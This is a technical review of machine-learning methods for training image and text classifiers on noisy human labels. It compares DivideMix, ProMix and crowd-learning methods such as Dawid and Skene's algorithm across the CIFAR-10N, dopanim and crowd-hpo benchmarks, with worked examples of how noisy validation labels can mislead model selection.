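When worst-case labels replace aggregate labels, accuracy drops by 10.08 percentage points with ordinary training but only 2.45 with DivideMix. DivideMix trained on the worst-case labels is almost as accurate as ordinary training on clean labels (92.92%).

DivideMix's accuracy is 2.45 points lower with the worst-case labels than with the aggregate ones, which is a large relative increase in mistakes because it makes few to begin with. On the 10,000 test images, its mistakes rise from 499 to 744, an increase of 49%. With ordinary training, they rise from 1,223 to 2,231, an increase of 82%. DivideMix is much more robust whether measured by lost accuracy or by the relative increase in mistakes, but a user who cares about the number of mistakes would notice the difference between the two label sets.

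Part of DivideMix's lead comes from its second network and mixup, which improve accuracy even without label noise. DivideMix and ELR+ both use them, and both reach about 95.4% on clean labels, some 2.4 points above ordinary training. Both additions help more on the worst-case set, where ELR+ is 7.5 points more accurate than ELR. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how much of the remaining gap between, say, Co-teaching and DivideMix comes from how each method treats suspect labels.

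### Why human errors cost more than artificial ones

Ordinary training on the human labels leads to about two-thirds more mistakes than training on artificial labels with the same transition matrix (22.31% against 13.31%). Forward T's error rate increases almost as much, which makes sense because it models only the matrix.

Wei and colleagues' summary of these gaps lists 0.29 points for DivideMix on the worst-case set, but their full results give 93.55 − 92.56 = 0.99. The summary row seems to have shifted by one column, since 0.29 is the gap for the third random set. DivideMix loses little by either figure.

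Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to networks memorizing human errors more readily than artificial ones. To measure memorization, they trained an ordinary network on the aggregate, first random and worst-case label sets, and on artificial versions of each. After each stage of training, they counted an image as memorized if the network gave any class a probability above 95%, separating correctly labeled images from mislabeled ones.

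Their explanation fits the pattern in the table. Ordinary training, Forward T and GCE keep using every label and lose 6 to 9 points. Co-teaching and DivideMix drop many of the labels that are hard for the network to fit and lose 1 or 2 points.

Memorization late in training is probably only part of the explanation. *ε-Softmax* (2025) reprints the benchmark's figures and describes them as best-epoch accuracies, the highest test accuracy reached at any point in training. That seems right, since ordinary training could hardly end at 86.69% with 40% of the labels wrong. If so, the 9-point gap is already present when test accuracy peaks, before the network has fitted most of the wrong labels. Human errors must already be lowering its accuracy by then, as we would expect if they fall on images that resemble the wrong class.

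Selecting the worst labels isn't the main cause either. Ordinary training loses 4.4 points to human errors on the aggregate set and 4.5 to 6.0 on the three random sets, where nobody selected for errors.

ELR seems to be an exception, since it scores 1.64 points higher with human errors than with artificial ones. This is better explained by ELR's trouble with that artificial noise than by human errors being easy, because it does unusually badly on the artificial labels, nearly five points below ordinary training. ELR+ scores 3.71 points higher with human errors, though its accuracy on the artificial labels varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 2.66 points).

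On CIFAR-100N, the gap almost disappears. With about 40% of the labels wrong in both cases, ordinary training has 55.50% accuracy with human labels and 56.70% with artificial ones. Forward T and Co-teaching do slightly better with the human labels. This may be because many of the 100 classes are so narrow that images within a class differ less in how confusing they are. Wei and colleagues' test found clear evidence of instance-dependent noise in only about half of the classes.

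Artificial noise that depends on the image is not a full substitute for human errors. Xiao and colleagues list results for such noise on CIFAR-10 at a 40% rate. DivideMix reaches 95.07% accuracy, 2.5 points above its result on the worst-case human labels, while ordinary training reaches 76.23%, slightly below its result on those labels. DivideMix's advantage over ordinary training is therefore larger with the artificial noise than with the human labels. These figures come from several papers, and DivideMix does worse at 20% noise (93.33%) than at 40%, which suggests that the settings differed too.

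### The best epoch, the last epoch and other differences between papers

Published accuracies for the same method on the same worst-case labels can differ by more than 20 points. Englesson and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training and choose settings using noisy validation labels. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) uses a small 8-layer network for CIFAR-10.

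| Source | Ordinary training | GCE | Gain from GCE, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 77.69% | 80.66% | 3.0 |
| *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* | 61.82% | 75.34% | 13.5 |
| Englesson and colleagues | 59.01% | 77.48% | 18.5 |

GCE's accuracy varies by only about five points, but the accuracy of ordinary training varies much more, so the apparent benefit of GCE ranges from 3 to 18 points. The main reason is probably the choice of which epoch to report. Accuracy at the best epoch leaves out the damage from later memorization. GCE slows that memorization, so it helps most when training runs to the end.

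Best-epoch results show only the network's peak performance during training, because finding the best epoch requires clean labels. *SelectMix* (2025) reports results from both the best and the last epoch on CIFAR-10N, so readers can see how much a method depends on stopping at the right time.

Accuracy also depends on the training recipe. *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 82.27% on the worst-case set for a ResNet-34 with ordinary training. That is 4.6 points above the benchmark's figure for the same kind of network, and above its figures for Forward T, GCE and several other robust methods.

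Chhabra and colleagues then removed the 5% of images with the most unusual gradients, which record how training on an image would change each of the network's weights. Retraining on the remaining images raised accuracy by about two points, to 84.20%. The set had about 20,100 wrong labels, so removing 2,500 images could have eliminated at most an eighth of the errors. The gain is respectable given that limit, but it is less than half the difference between the two ordinary baselines.

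A comparison that mixes such figures can easily credit a method with improvements that come from elsewhere. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) tries to avoid this by giving the methods it compares on CIFAR-100N the same kinds of extras, such as a second network and mixup. The top three methods are then within about a point of each other, with 72.33% for the paper's own method, 71.97% for one based on ε-softmax and 71.13% for DivideMix.

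### The current record, and how much room is left

Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on CIFAR-10N-Worst*, a community copy of an archived leaderboard, ranks ProMix first.

| Method | Accuracy on the worst-case set |
|---|---|
| ProMix | 96.16% |
| PSSCL | 95.12% |
| PGDF | 93.65% |
| ILL | 93.58% |
| SOP+ | 93.24% |
| DivideMix | 92.56% |

The ProMix paper reports an accuracy of 96.34%. The leaderboard's figure may come from an earlier version, which won a 2022 competition for learning with noisy labels. The 96.34% is probably a last-epoch figure, because Xiao and colleagues list it beside results that match their last-epoch accuracies on artificial noise. They took the other methods' results from earlier papers. If those are best-epoch figures, the comparison slightly understates ProMix's lead.

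In other respects, the comparison favours ProMix. It trains two 18-layer networks for 600 epochs each and combines their predictions, while the ordinary baseline trains one 34-layer network for 100 epochs. ProMix therefore makes at least 12 times as many passes through the data, though with smaller networks. Even the simpler DivideMix took 4.8 times as long to run as one of the selection methods in the experiments of *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*.

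More recent papers haven't clearly beaten the record. The new loss in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reaches 81.95% on the worst-case set, and Chhabra and colleagues' best result is 84.20%. Neither uses ProMix's extras, and both are better compared with ordinary training. The 2026 loss improves on its own baseline by 20 points and on GCE by 6.6, which is useful to anyone training one small network without semi-supervised learning.

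Methods with a large training budget have little room left to improve on this test. ProMix misclassifies 366 of the 10,000 test images after training on the worst-case labels and 235 after training on the aggregate ones. Cutting the noise rate from 40% to 9% would therefore prevent only 131 mistakes. An accuracy near 96.3% has a margin of error of about ±0.4 points from the choice of test images alone, so small improvements would be hard to interpret unless the methods were compared image by image.

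Zhu and colleagues conjecture that a wrong class is the most likely label for at most 4% of these images, which also suggests that little room for improvement remains. If the true share is close to 4%, a method that learned the most likely label for every image would score about 96%, which ProMix already does. Scoring much higher would require information that the labels do not contain. If the share is lower than 4%, methods could still improve a little.

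Gains on artificial noise are also small when accuracy is already high. *XMix* extends ProMix with a more balanced selection and labels borrowed from similar images. It gains at most 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 with 20% or 50% symmetric noise, where ProMix already exceeds 97% accuracy. With 90% noise, it raises accuracy from 93.4% to 95.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.9% to 68.0% on CIFAR-100.

There is more room for improvement on CIFAR-100N. ProMix reaches 73.79% accuracy on it, compared with 82.39% at the end of training on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise. Better methods may never eliminate all of that difference, because some pictures, like the one of the man with the flatfish, fit more than one class.

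A high score on the worst-case set is also weak evidence of how a method will perform on other datasets. Clothing1M contains a million pictures from online shops. Their labels were taken from the surrounding text, and an estimated 38% are wrong. Xiao and colleagues list accuracies on this dataset of 69.21% for ordinary training, 74.76% for DivideMix and 74.94% for ProMix. ProMix leads DivideMix by 3.78 points on the worst-case set but by only 0.18 points on Clothing1M.

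*Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) finds that several methods that do well on artificial noise do worse on ANIMAL-10N, a set of human-labelled photographs of lookalike animals, and suggests that some may be tuned to artificial errors. Its own method scores 84.3%, the highest in its table. But Xiao and colleagues had already reported 89.98% for ProMix on the same dataset, with a similar 19-layer network. The table omits this result, the strongest before the paper, so ranking first in it is weak evidence of progress.

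### Pretrained and vision-language networks

The leaderboard copy lists all 25 entries as using no extra data. But many people now start from a network pretrained on millions of other images, and this could change which methods are worth using.

CLIP, a vision-language network trained on pictures paired with text, can classify an image by comparing it with a description of each class. This is called zero-shot classification, and noisy labels cannot affect it because it uses no training labels. However, *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that zero-shot CLIP is only moderately accurate and that robust forms of prompt tuning beat it. Prompt tuning uses training labels to adjust these descriptions while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Using CLIP's own predictions as the training labels brought little improvement. Even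 unreliable labels therefore contain information that CLIP lacks, at least under the artificial noise in these tests.

CLIP can also be used to check the labels, and unlike Co-teaching and DivideMix, it was not trained on the labels it checks. *CLIPCleaner* (2024) used it to select labels in CIFAR-10 with artificial instance-dependent noise. In the four settings, 99.0% to 99.7% of the selected labels were correct, and the selection included 71% to 79% of all the correct labels. This should help with blurred trucks that are mostly labeled "automobile", since CLIP has not learned from the annotators' mistakes. However, CLIP may misclassify the same images, and a test on human labels would be needed to find out.

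Adapting such a network to noisy labels can also distort its features, which *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors* (2024) identifies as the main difficulty in training CLIP on such labels.

The network that performs best with clean labels may not perform best with noisy ones. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares three pretrained networks for detecting diseases in chest X-rays. DINOv3 and DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and the third network was trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. With clean labels, DINOv3 had an AUROC of 90.3%, DINOv2 89.0% and the ImageNet network 86.4%. With 40% artificial noise, DINOv3 fell to third place, behind the ImageNet network at 80.7%. For atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), DINOv3 lost 33.9 points, while the ImageNet network lost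 1.2. X-rays are very different from CIFAR-10, so we can't use these results to predict how networks would rank on the worst-case set.

Pretraining does not prevent memorization either. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, both pretrained on ImageNet, with ordinary training on the worst-case labels. After 40 epochs, each network had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels.

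After two epochs, the loss separated right from wrong labels well, but its AUROC fell to between 73% and 76% by the end of training. A method that selects labels by loss therefore still has to do so early in training, even when it starts from a pretrained network.

Li and colleagues propose finding the wrong labels after training. Their method uses the pattern of each image's gradient rather than its overall size, which shrinks once the network has fitted a label.

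1. For each image, compute how strongly its label would change each of a chosen set of weights, and divide by the total.
2. Average these patterns over all the images with the same label.
3. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the image's pattern.
4. Recompute the image's pattern with that class as its label.
5. Flag the original label if the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fitted the old one.

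The pattern depends on both the picture and the label. For a picture of a truck labelled "automobile", it combines the visual features of a truck with the corrections from the label "automobile", so it matches neither class well. Relabelling the picture "truck" makes the pattern match the truck class again.

Before any relabelling, a score based on these patterns has an AUROC of 94% to 96% on the worst-case set, even after the network has memorized the labels. With ViT-S, the full procedure flags 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of its flags are correct. With ConvNeXt-T, it flags 61%, and 98% of its flags are correct.

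The share of flagged labels also gives an estimate of the noise rate, but the estimate is too low. It would be about 40.2% × 0.72/0.97 = 30% for ViT-S and about 25% for ConvNeXt-T. Removing the images flagged by ViT-S from the worst-case set would leave a noise rate of about 16%, roughly that of a single worker's labels.

Retraining without the flagged images raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings that Li and colleagues tried, by 11.6 points on average. Their baseline was a network trained well past its peak, so stopping training earlier might have achieved part of the gain. The procedure also depends on each label's average pattern being mostly right. If nearly all the blurred trucks are labeled "automobile", they form part of the "automobile" average, and the test is less likely to flag them.

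## Methods that know who gave each label, and how their settings are chosen

Annotators differ widely in accuracy. For spc, the set of sentences from film reviews, Herde and colleagues report a mean annotator accuracy of 77.1% with a standard deviation of 17.2 points, so some annotators are nearly perfect and others are close to guessing. A method that uses annotators' identities can account for these differences.

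### Majority voting and Dawid and Skene's algorithm

Majority voting gives every annotator one vote. It needs no estimates of anyone's skill, but two careless people can outvote a careful one.

In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published an expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm that estimates each annotator's confusion matrix without any clean labels. Two of the methods that Tanno and colleagues tested are also EM methods.

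1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each item's class.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each annotator gave each label to each class. These shares are the confusion matrices.
3. Use the matrices to recompute the probability of every class for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities settle. An item that is 40% likely to be a truck counts as 0.4 of a truck.

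For step 3, the algorithm multiplies the share of items in a class by each annotator's chance of giving the label they gave:

P(class k | labels) ∝ P(k) × P(label 1 | k, annotator 1) × P(label 2 | k, annotator 2) × …

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara label 50 trucks and 50 automobiles. Ann labels everything correctly. Ben and Cara each mislabel 20% of the trucks as automobiles, independently of each other, but label every automobile correctly.

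| Ann | Ben | Cara | Images | Majority vote | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck | truck | truck | 32 | truck | truck |
| truck | truck | automobile | 8 | truck | truck |
| truck | automobile | truck | 8 | truck | truck |
| truck | automobile | automobile | 2 | automobile | truck |
| automobile | automobile | automobile | 50 | automobile | automobile |

The majority vote gets two trucks wrong. Taking it as correct for now, there are 48 trucks, and Ben called 8 of them "automobile", or 16.7%. So did Cara. There are 52 automobiles, and Ann called 2 of them "truck", or 3.8%. For the two disputed images, step 3 then gives

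- truck: 0.48 × 1 × 0.167 × 0.167 = 0.0133
- automobile: 0.52 × 0.038 × 1 × 1 = 0.0200

The probability of a truck is 0.0133/0.0333 = 40%, up from zero. In the next round the two images count partly as trucks, which slightly lowers the estimated accuracy of Ben and Cara and slightly raises Ann's, and the probability rises to 57%. Further rounds push it towards 100%. The algorithm ends up favouring Ann's labels over the other two annotators', although its input didn't identify her as the expert.

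The algorithm needs many labels from each person to estimate their confusion matrix. A matrix for ten classes has 90 free entries, and the average CIFAR-10N worker labelled only about 20 images of each class. The algorithm also does not use the images themselves. Goh and colleagues point out that it therefore does poorly on items with few labels, because it cannot use information from similar items.

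### Shared mistakes

The formula multiplies the annotators' probabilities, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the true class. Suppose Ben and Cara each still mislabel 20% of the trucks, but now they mislabel the same ten blurred ones. All three then label 40 images "truck" and 50 "automobile", and only Ann labels the remaining ten "truck".

The majority vote now labels 40 images "truck", and neither Ben nor Cara called any of those "automobile". The algorithm therefore estimates that they never make this mistake and assigns the ten disputed images zero probability of being trucks, which no later round can change. It estimates that Ben and Cara make no errors and that Ann mislabels one automobile in six.

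This explanation fits the counts exactly, while the true one fits them badly because the algorithm assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, and independent mistakes would fall mostly on different images. The algorithm therefore rates the best annotator as the worst.

Shared mistakes also make the algorithm too confident. Suppose three annotators are each right 70% of the time on two equally common classes, and all three agree. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they are right is 0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 70%, because the second and third labels add no information.

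Some later methods relax the assumption a little. GLAD, which Goh and colleagues describe alongside Dawid and Skene's algorithm, gives each annotator a skill α and each item a number β that is low for hard items. The annotator is right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), so a hard image lowers everyone's accuracy. But when both numbers are positive, this probability never falls below 50%. GLAD can therefore represent an image on which people guess, but not one that most competent people get wrong, such as a blurred truck that they call an automobile.

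CROWDLAB, Goh and colleagues' own method, adds a classifier's prediction to the annotators' votes and weights each person by how often they agree with the others. The method is simple and needs few labels per person, but it also gives people more weight when they share mistakes. In the example with the ten blurred trucks, Ben and Cara would each get a weight of 0.875 and Ann 0.75.

### Learning the classifier and the annotators together

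More recent methods estimate each annotator's confusion matrix while training the network, as Tanno and colleagues did with simulated annotators. The network can combine information from similar images, so one label per image is enough.

Suppose the network thinks an image is 70% likely to be a truck and 30% likely to be an automobile, and an annotator labels it "automobile". If the annotator is Ben, who calls 40% of trucks automobiles, the probability of a truck falls only to 0.28/0.58 = 48%. If it is Ann, who makes that mistake 2% of the time, the probability falls to 0.014/0.314 = 4%. Both calculations assume that neither annotator ever calls an automobile a truck. Ann's labels therefore influence the network far more.

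The methods differ mainly in how they stop the network from confusing its own errors with those of the annotators.

- Crowd-layer (2018) gives each annotator a matrix whose entries can take any value, and converts the result into probabilities afterwards. Nothing else constrains the matrices.
- Trace-reg (2019) is the method of Tanno and colleagues, with its trace penalty.
- Geo-reg (2023) adds a different term. In one version, geo-reg-f, the term favours solutions where the network's predictions are spread widely over the classes. In the other, geo-reg-w, it acts on the annotators' matrices.
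- Annot-mix (2024) lets an annotator's matrix vary with the image and trains on blends of two images, as in mixup, while keeping track of who gave each label.

Letting each annotator's confusion matrix vary with the image should in principle help with labeling errors on blurred images of trucks, but it also makes it harder to tell an annotator's errors from the network's.

Conal (2021) models shared mistakes directly by giving each annotator a personal confusion matrix and adding one matrix common to all of them. For each image and annotator, it estimates how much of the label comes from the common matrix. This removes the false assumption that Ben and Cara's mistakes are unrelated, but the network still has to learn what the blurred trucks really are from other images or other annotators.

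### The dopanim benchmark

Herde and colleagues compared ten such methods, counting majority voting as one, on the seven label sets they made for dopanim. They used a frozen DINOv2 network, so training changed only a small classifier on top. They ran each experiment ten times.

With all the labels, majority voting reaches 80.3% test accuracy, and the two best methods, geo-reg-f and annot-mix, reach 84.2%. Training on the true labels gives 89.0%, so these two methods, which use who gave each label, close a little under half of the gap between voting and true labels. Crowd-layer does worse than voting, at 75.2%.

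Knowing who gave each label helps more when labels are scarce. Crowd-ar, which estimates how reliable each annotator is on each image, reaches 79.3% with one random label per image. This is within one percentage point of majority voting on all the labels and takes a fifth of the annotation work.

The table gives each method's average rank over the seven label sets, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. Union-net uses one large matrix for all annotators, while madl and crowd-ar let reliability depend on the image.

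| Method | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| annot-mix | 1.00 | 1.29 | 2.86 |
| geo-reg-f | 2.57 | 2.57 | 3.14 |
| geo-reg-w | 3.29 | 4.29 | 4.00 |
| union-net | 4.29 | 5.71 | 6.00 |
| madl | 6.00 | 4.29 | 3.43 |
| crowd-ar | 6.29 | 7.71 | 9.57 |
| conal | 6.43 | 6.43 | 7.43 |
| trace-reg | 7.43 | 6.00 | 5.43 |
| crowd-layer | 8.14 | 9.86 | 8.71 |
| majority voting | 9.57 | 6.86 | 4.43 |

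Majority voting ranks last on accuracy but fifth on calibration. This makes sense because a network trained on voted labels is given trucks with both labels and learns to be unsure about them. The other methods try to remove the annotators' errors from the prediction, which makes the network more confident, but that confidence is misplaced if the methods estimate those errors wrongly.

On the three worst-case sets, crowd-ar is about as accurate as trace-reg, but its probabilities are much worse. Each cell below gives trace-reg first and crowd-ar second.

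| Label set | Wrong labels | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-1 | 77.6% | 27.7%, 27.7% | 0.94, 1.32 | 0.35, 0.63 |
| Worst-2 | 62.7% | 46.5%, 46.2% | 0.66, 0.96 | 0.21, 0.45 |
| Worst-v | 45.2% | 67.1%, 66.4% | 0.43, 0.57 | 0.12, 0.23 |
| One random label | 32.5% | 74.4%, 79.3% | 0.36, 0.34 | 0.09, 0.14 |
| All labels | 32.7% | 81.6%, 83.0% | 0.29, 0.28 | 0.14, 0.12 |

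On worst-1, both methods classify 27.7% of the test images correctly, so comparing accuracy alone would miss the difference in their probabilities. The calibration errors suggest that trace-reg's average confidence is around 60% and crowd-ar's is around 90%. Giving all 15 animals the same probability for every image would result in a Brier score of 0.93. By that measure, trace-reg's probabilities are no better than equal probabilities, and crowd-ar's are considerably worse.

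The low accuracy on worst-1 is not surprising, because Tanno and colleagues' proof assumes that each label is given most often to its own class, which is probably not true there. Two of the four groups of lookalikes contain just three animals. If the labels for those animals were right at the average rate of 22.4% and the errors stayed in the group, each of the two wrong animals would get about 39% of the labels on average, far more than the right one.

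### Asking annotators how sure they are

The dopanim annotators set a slider for every class, so Herde and colleagues could also use the likelihoods people gave to the classes they did not choose. They normalized the likelihoods, used them as weights in the vote, and trained the same network on the result. This raised the accuracy of majority voting by 9.0 points on worst-1, 8.4 on worst-2 and 5.3 on worst-v. On the four other label sets, the change ranged from −0.7 to +2.2 points.

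With only one annotation per image, weighting cannot change which class has the highest likelihood. The gain on worst-1 therefore presumably comes from training on the whole spread of likelihoods. An annotator who wrongly said "leopard" may still have put the jaguar slider at 40%, and a hard label omits that information. Collecting it takes little extra effort, because the same person is already looking at the picture.

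Self-reported confidence has limits, because people who were very sure tended to be right less often than they thought, and a slider can't distinguish a confident shared mistake from a confident correct answer. Facts about the annotators helped less. Their scores on a short wildlife quiz correlated strongly with their accuracy, but when Herde and colleagues gave annot-mix such facts as extra input, its accuracy on worst-1 rose by only 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Its accuracy on every other set changed by less than half a point.

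### Who ran the comparison, and with which settings

Herde and colleagues disclose that annot-mix and madl come from the same research group as the benchmark, so annot-mix's perfect record on accuracy calls for some caution. But the ranking doesn't look like simple favouritism, because the runner-up, geo-reg, comes from another group and madl finished in the middle.

In a comparison like this, the choice of settings probably matters more than who chose them. A network's settings, or hyperparameters, include how fast it learns, how long it trains and how strong any penalty is. For dopanim, Herde and colleagues tuned the general settings on 750 images with clean labels, using a network trained on clean labels, and applied them to every method. For each method's own settings, they followed its inventors' recommendations. This treats all the methods the same way, but settings that suit a network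 trained on clean labels may not suit one that has to estimate how reliable each annotator is.

Herde and colleagues tested this themselves a year later in *crowd-hpo*. They looked at 15 earlier experimental studies of learning from crowds and found none that had systematically chosen settings using noisy crowd labels. Some used default values throughout. Others tuned on clean labels, which people who have to rely on a crowd usually don't have.

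### Choosing settings with noisy labels only

Crowd-hpo covers 13 methods and 35 label sets, seven for each of its five datasets. For every combination, Herde and colleagues

1. drew 50 configurations from fixed ranges, for example 5, 30 or 50 epochs of training;
2. split the training items into five parts, trained on four and scored on the fifth, and repeated this so that each part served once for scoring (five-fold cross-validation);
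3. picked the configuration with the best score;
4. trained with it on all the items from five random starts, and measured the error on clean test labels.

That came to 116,025 training runs. The scoring in step 2 is the hard part because the held-out items have only crowd labels. Herde and colleagues tried five ways of scoring a configuration, plus a combination of them.

| Criterion | What the network has to predict |
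|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common label for each held-out item |
| Weighted vote | The winning label when each vote counts in proportion to the annotator's estimated accuracy |
| Weighted vote and items | The same, with more weight on items that have many labels from reliable people |
| Individual labels | Each annotator's own label, mistakes included |
| Weighted individual labels | The same, with more weight on labels from reliable people |
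| Ensemble | Nothing new: rank the configurations by each of the other five criteria and take the best average rank |

The weights can change the outcome. If one annotator with an estimated accuracy of 0.9 chooses "truck" and two with estimated accuracies of 0.3 and 0.4 choose "automobile", the plain vote gives "automobile" and the weighted vote gives "truck" (0.9 against 0.7). But the accuracy estimates come from the model being scored. If they are wrong, some of the labels used to test the model will be wrong too, and its score may be too high.

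Averaged over all the label sets, choosing settings with clean labels worked best, and the six criteria that use noisy labels came fairly close. The ensemble was the most dependable of the six. The plain majority vote was weaker but still much better than default settings. Default settings did poorly for every method, and so did settings tuned on clean labels for an ordinary network, the approach Herde and colleagues used in the dopanim benchmark.

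In spc's worst-2 label set, 47.1% of the labels are wrong. Training on the true labels instead gives a test error of 15.7%. Coin-net (2024) also allows for unusual items where the annotators' usual matrices do not apply.

| Method | Default settings | Chosen with clean labels | Chosen with the noisy ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| union-net-a | 30.1% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| annot-mix | 25.5% | 17.4% | 16.7% |
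| coin-net | 31.0% | 24.7% | 16.4% |
| crowd-ar | 35.7% | 24.9% | 24.9% |

Although nearly half the labels are wrong, three of the four methods come within about a point of training on the true labels, using settings chosen without any clean labels. For coin-net, choosing settings by the noisy criteria even gave much better settings than choosing them with clean labels. Herde and colleagues suggest that the best settings for four-fifths of the data may not be the best for all of it, and chance must play some part too.

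Default settings also change which method looks best. On the same set, Dawid and Skene's 1979 algorithm has an error of 28.3% by default, lower than the errors of union-net-a, coin-net and crowd-ar, networks designed four decades later. With settings chosen from noisy labels, its error falls to 19.6%, but union-net-a and coin-net do better. On the full reuters set, crowd-layer falls from first place to fifth when every method has well-chosen settings, and madl rises from ninth to first.

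Trace-reg benefits particularly often from tuning. On mgc's worst-2 set, its error is 66.1% with settings tuned for an ordinary network on clean labels and 47.9% with the settings that several of the noisy criteria selected. Its low rank in the dopanim benchmark may partly reflect the settings used there. Annot-mix, geo-reg-f and coin-net do well in crowd-hpo whichever criterion is used to choose the settings. Two of those three come from outside the group, so this part of the ranking seems fairly reliable.

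### How much identities help on the worst labels

The same results show that knowing who gave each label can't help much on the full spc set, which has 5.5 labels per sentence, if the settings are well chosen. Majority voting then has an error of 15.2%, the same as training on the true labels, so no method can improve on it by much. With default settings, voting has an error of 17.9%, so the settings matter more than the method here.

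On spc's worst-2 set, majority voting has an error of 28.9%, compared with 19.6% for Dawid and Skene's algorithm and about 16.5% for the best networks. Most of the improvement here comes from weighting the annotators, and a smaller part comes from using the network.

The results are different on mgc, the music clips. In the worst-2 set, where 72.5% of the labels are wrong, majority voting and Dawid and Skene's algorithm both have an error of 73.3%, while trace-reg and madl have errors between 47% and 48%. With 37 workers, 700 clips and about two labels per clip, each worker gave only around 36 labels, far too few to estimate a confusion matrix with 90 free entries by counting. The networks can also use what the clips sound like. Even on worst-1, where 87.4% of the labels are wrong, geo-reg-f has an error of 69.8%.

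### When wrong labels outnumber right ones

Spc's worst-1 set is the most revealing of the 35, because it has two classes and 63.4% of its labels are wrong. The results below for five methods are means over five random starts, with standard deviations in brackets. The noisy criterion is the plain majority vote, which here is each sentence's single label.

| Method | Default settings | Chosen with clean labels | Chosen with the noisy labels |
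|---|---|---|---|
| geo-reg-w | 52.2% | 18.2% (0.4) | 18.0% (0.2) |
| crowd-layer | 52.6% | 32.3% (27.6) | 32.3% (27.6) |
| coin-net | 52.3% | 43.3% (35.3) | 31.8% (20.5) |
| conal | 51.8% | 53.2% (1.4) | 52.0% (1.3) |
| union-net-a | 52.7% | 39.6% (26.2) | 81.5% (0.6) |

With default settings, every method is about as accurate as a coin toss. After tuning, crowd-layer and coin-net have mediocre averages but very large standard deviations. Crowd-layer's figures would fit four runs with an error near 20% and one near 82%. Coin-net's figures with clean labels would fit three runs near 17.5% and two near 82%.

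In the runs with 82% error, the network has evidently learned to tell positive from negative reviews about as well as in the good runs, but has swapped the two labels. Because there are only two classes, reversing every answer would reduce the error to 18%.

The labels have two possible explanations. Either the annotators are mostly wrong about the sentences, or they are mostly right and the classes are swapped, so that positive sentences count as negative and negative ones as positive. Both explanations predict much the same labels, and which one a run reaches seems to depend on its random start. When the noisy labels were used to choose its settings, Union-net-a reached the wrong explanation every time.

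It is harder to explain why geo-reg-w got the names right in every run. Sentences that no annotator misread keep their correct label in this set, and they are probably the clearest examples of praise or scorn. That may be enough for some methods to get the names right. A learner with a single anonymous label per item could use the same clue, but the methods here can also use the fact that some annotators supplied a larger share of the wrong labels than others.

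Clean validation labels did not solve the problem for crowd-layer or coin-net because they were used only to choose the settings, and the final runs then started from scratch. A few clean labels would be more useful for checking the finished network. On ten cleanly labelled sentences, a network with 82% accuracy would get more than half right about 98% of the time, while the same network with its outputs reversed almost never would.

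### When a noisy validation set is safe

These results bear on whether someone with only noisy labels can tell which network is best or when to stop training. The same question arises for methods that ignore who gave each label.

With symmetric noise, noisy validation labels can still rank networks correctly, given enough data. If 40% of the labels are wrong and there are ten classes, a network whose accuracy on clean labels is a agrees with the noisy labels at a rate of 0.6a + 0.044(1 − a). An accuracy of 90% becomes 54.4%, and 80% becomes 48.9%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks to 56% of its size, so the comparison needs roughly twice as many validation items.

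Pengfei Chen and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021. As Herde and colleagues summarize it, validation accuracy remains reliable when the noise is class-dependent and the correct label is the most common one for every class. Even then, accuracy measured on noisy labels can rank some pairs of networks in the wrong order.

Suppose half the images are trucks and half are automobiles, and annotators label 40% of the trucks "automobile" but never the reverse. Network A correctly classifies all the trucks and 80% of the automobiles, so its accuracy is 90%. Network B correctly classifies 70% of the trucks and all the automobiles, so its accuracy is 85%. On the noisy labels, however, A scores (0.60 + 0.80)/2 = 70% and B scores (0.54 + 1.00)/2 = 77%. A perfect network would score 80%. Choosing the network with the highest score on the noisy labels therefore selects a perfect network if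 there is one, but it can select a worse network when all the candidates are imperfect.

Spc's worst-1 set violates the theorem's condition. It has two classes and 63.4% of its labels are wrong, so most of the labels in at least one class must be wrong. Reversing all of a good network's answers will then usually make it agree with the noisy labels more often, unless its mistakes fall mainly on the sentences that people misread. Union-net-a's 81.5% error is what one would expect from choosing settings by their agreement with the noisy labels.

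The condition can also fail unnoticed. If the validation images in the toy problem of sharp and blurred vehicles have worst-of-three labels, a network that recognizes blurred trucks agrees with 10% of their labels, and one that repeats the annotators' mistake agrees with 88%. More validation data of the same kind would make the wrong choice more certain. If most trucks in the data were sharp, "truck" would still be the most common label for trucks overall, so the transition matrix would look safe.

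David Inouye and colleagues studied this kind of localized, systematic noise in 2017 and found, according to Herde and colleagues, that standard validation can be misleading. They estimated a model of the noise and added artificial errors drawn from it to the training labels, but not to the validation labels. A network flexible enough to fit small pockets of errors will then also fit the artificial ones, and it will score worse on validation because the validation labels don't contain them. Herde and colleagues report that this method improved on ordinary cross-validation.

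This approach probably works best for errors in small groups of examples that a simpler network would ignore. When nearly all the blurred trucks have the wrong label in both the training and validation data, a network that repeats the mistake still gets a better validation score.

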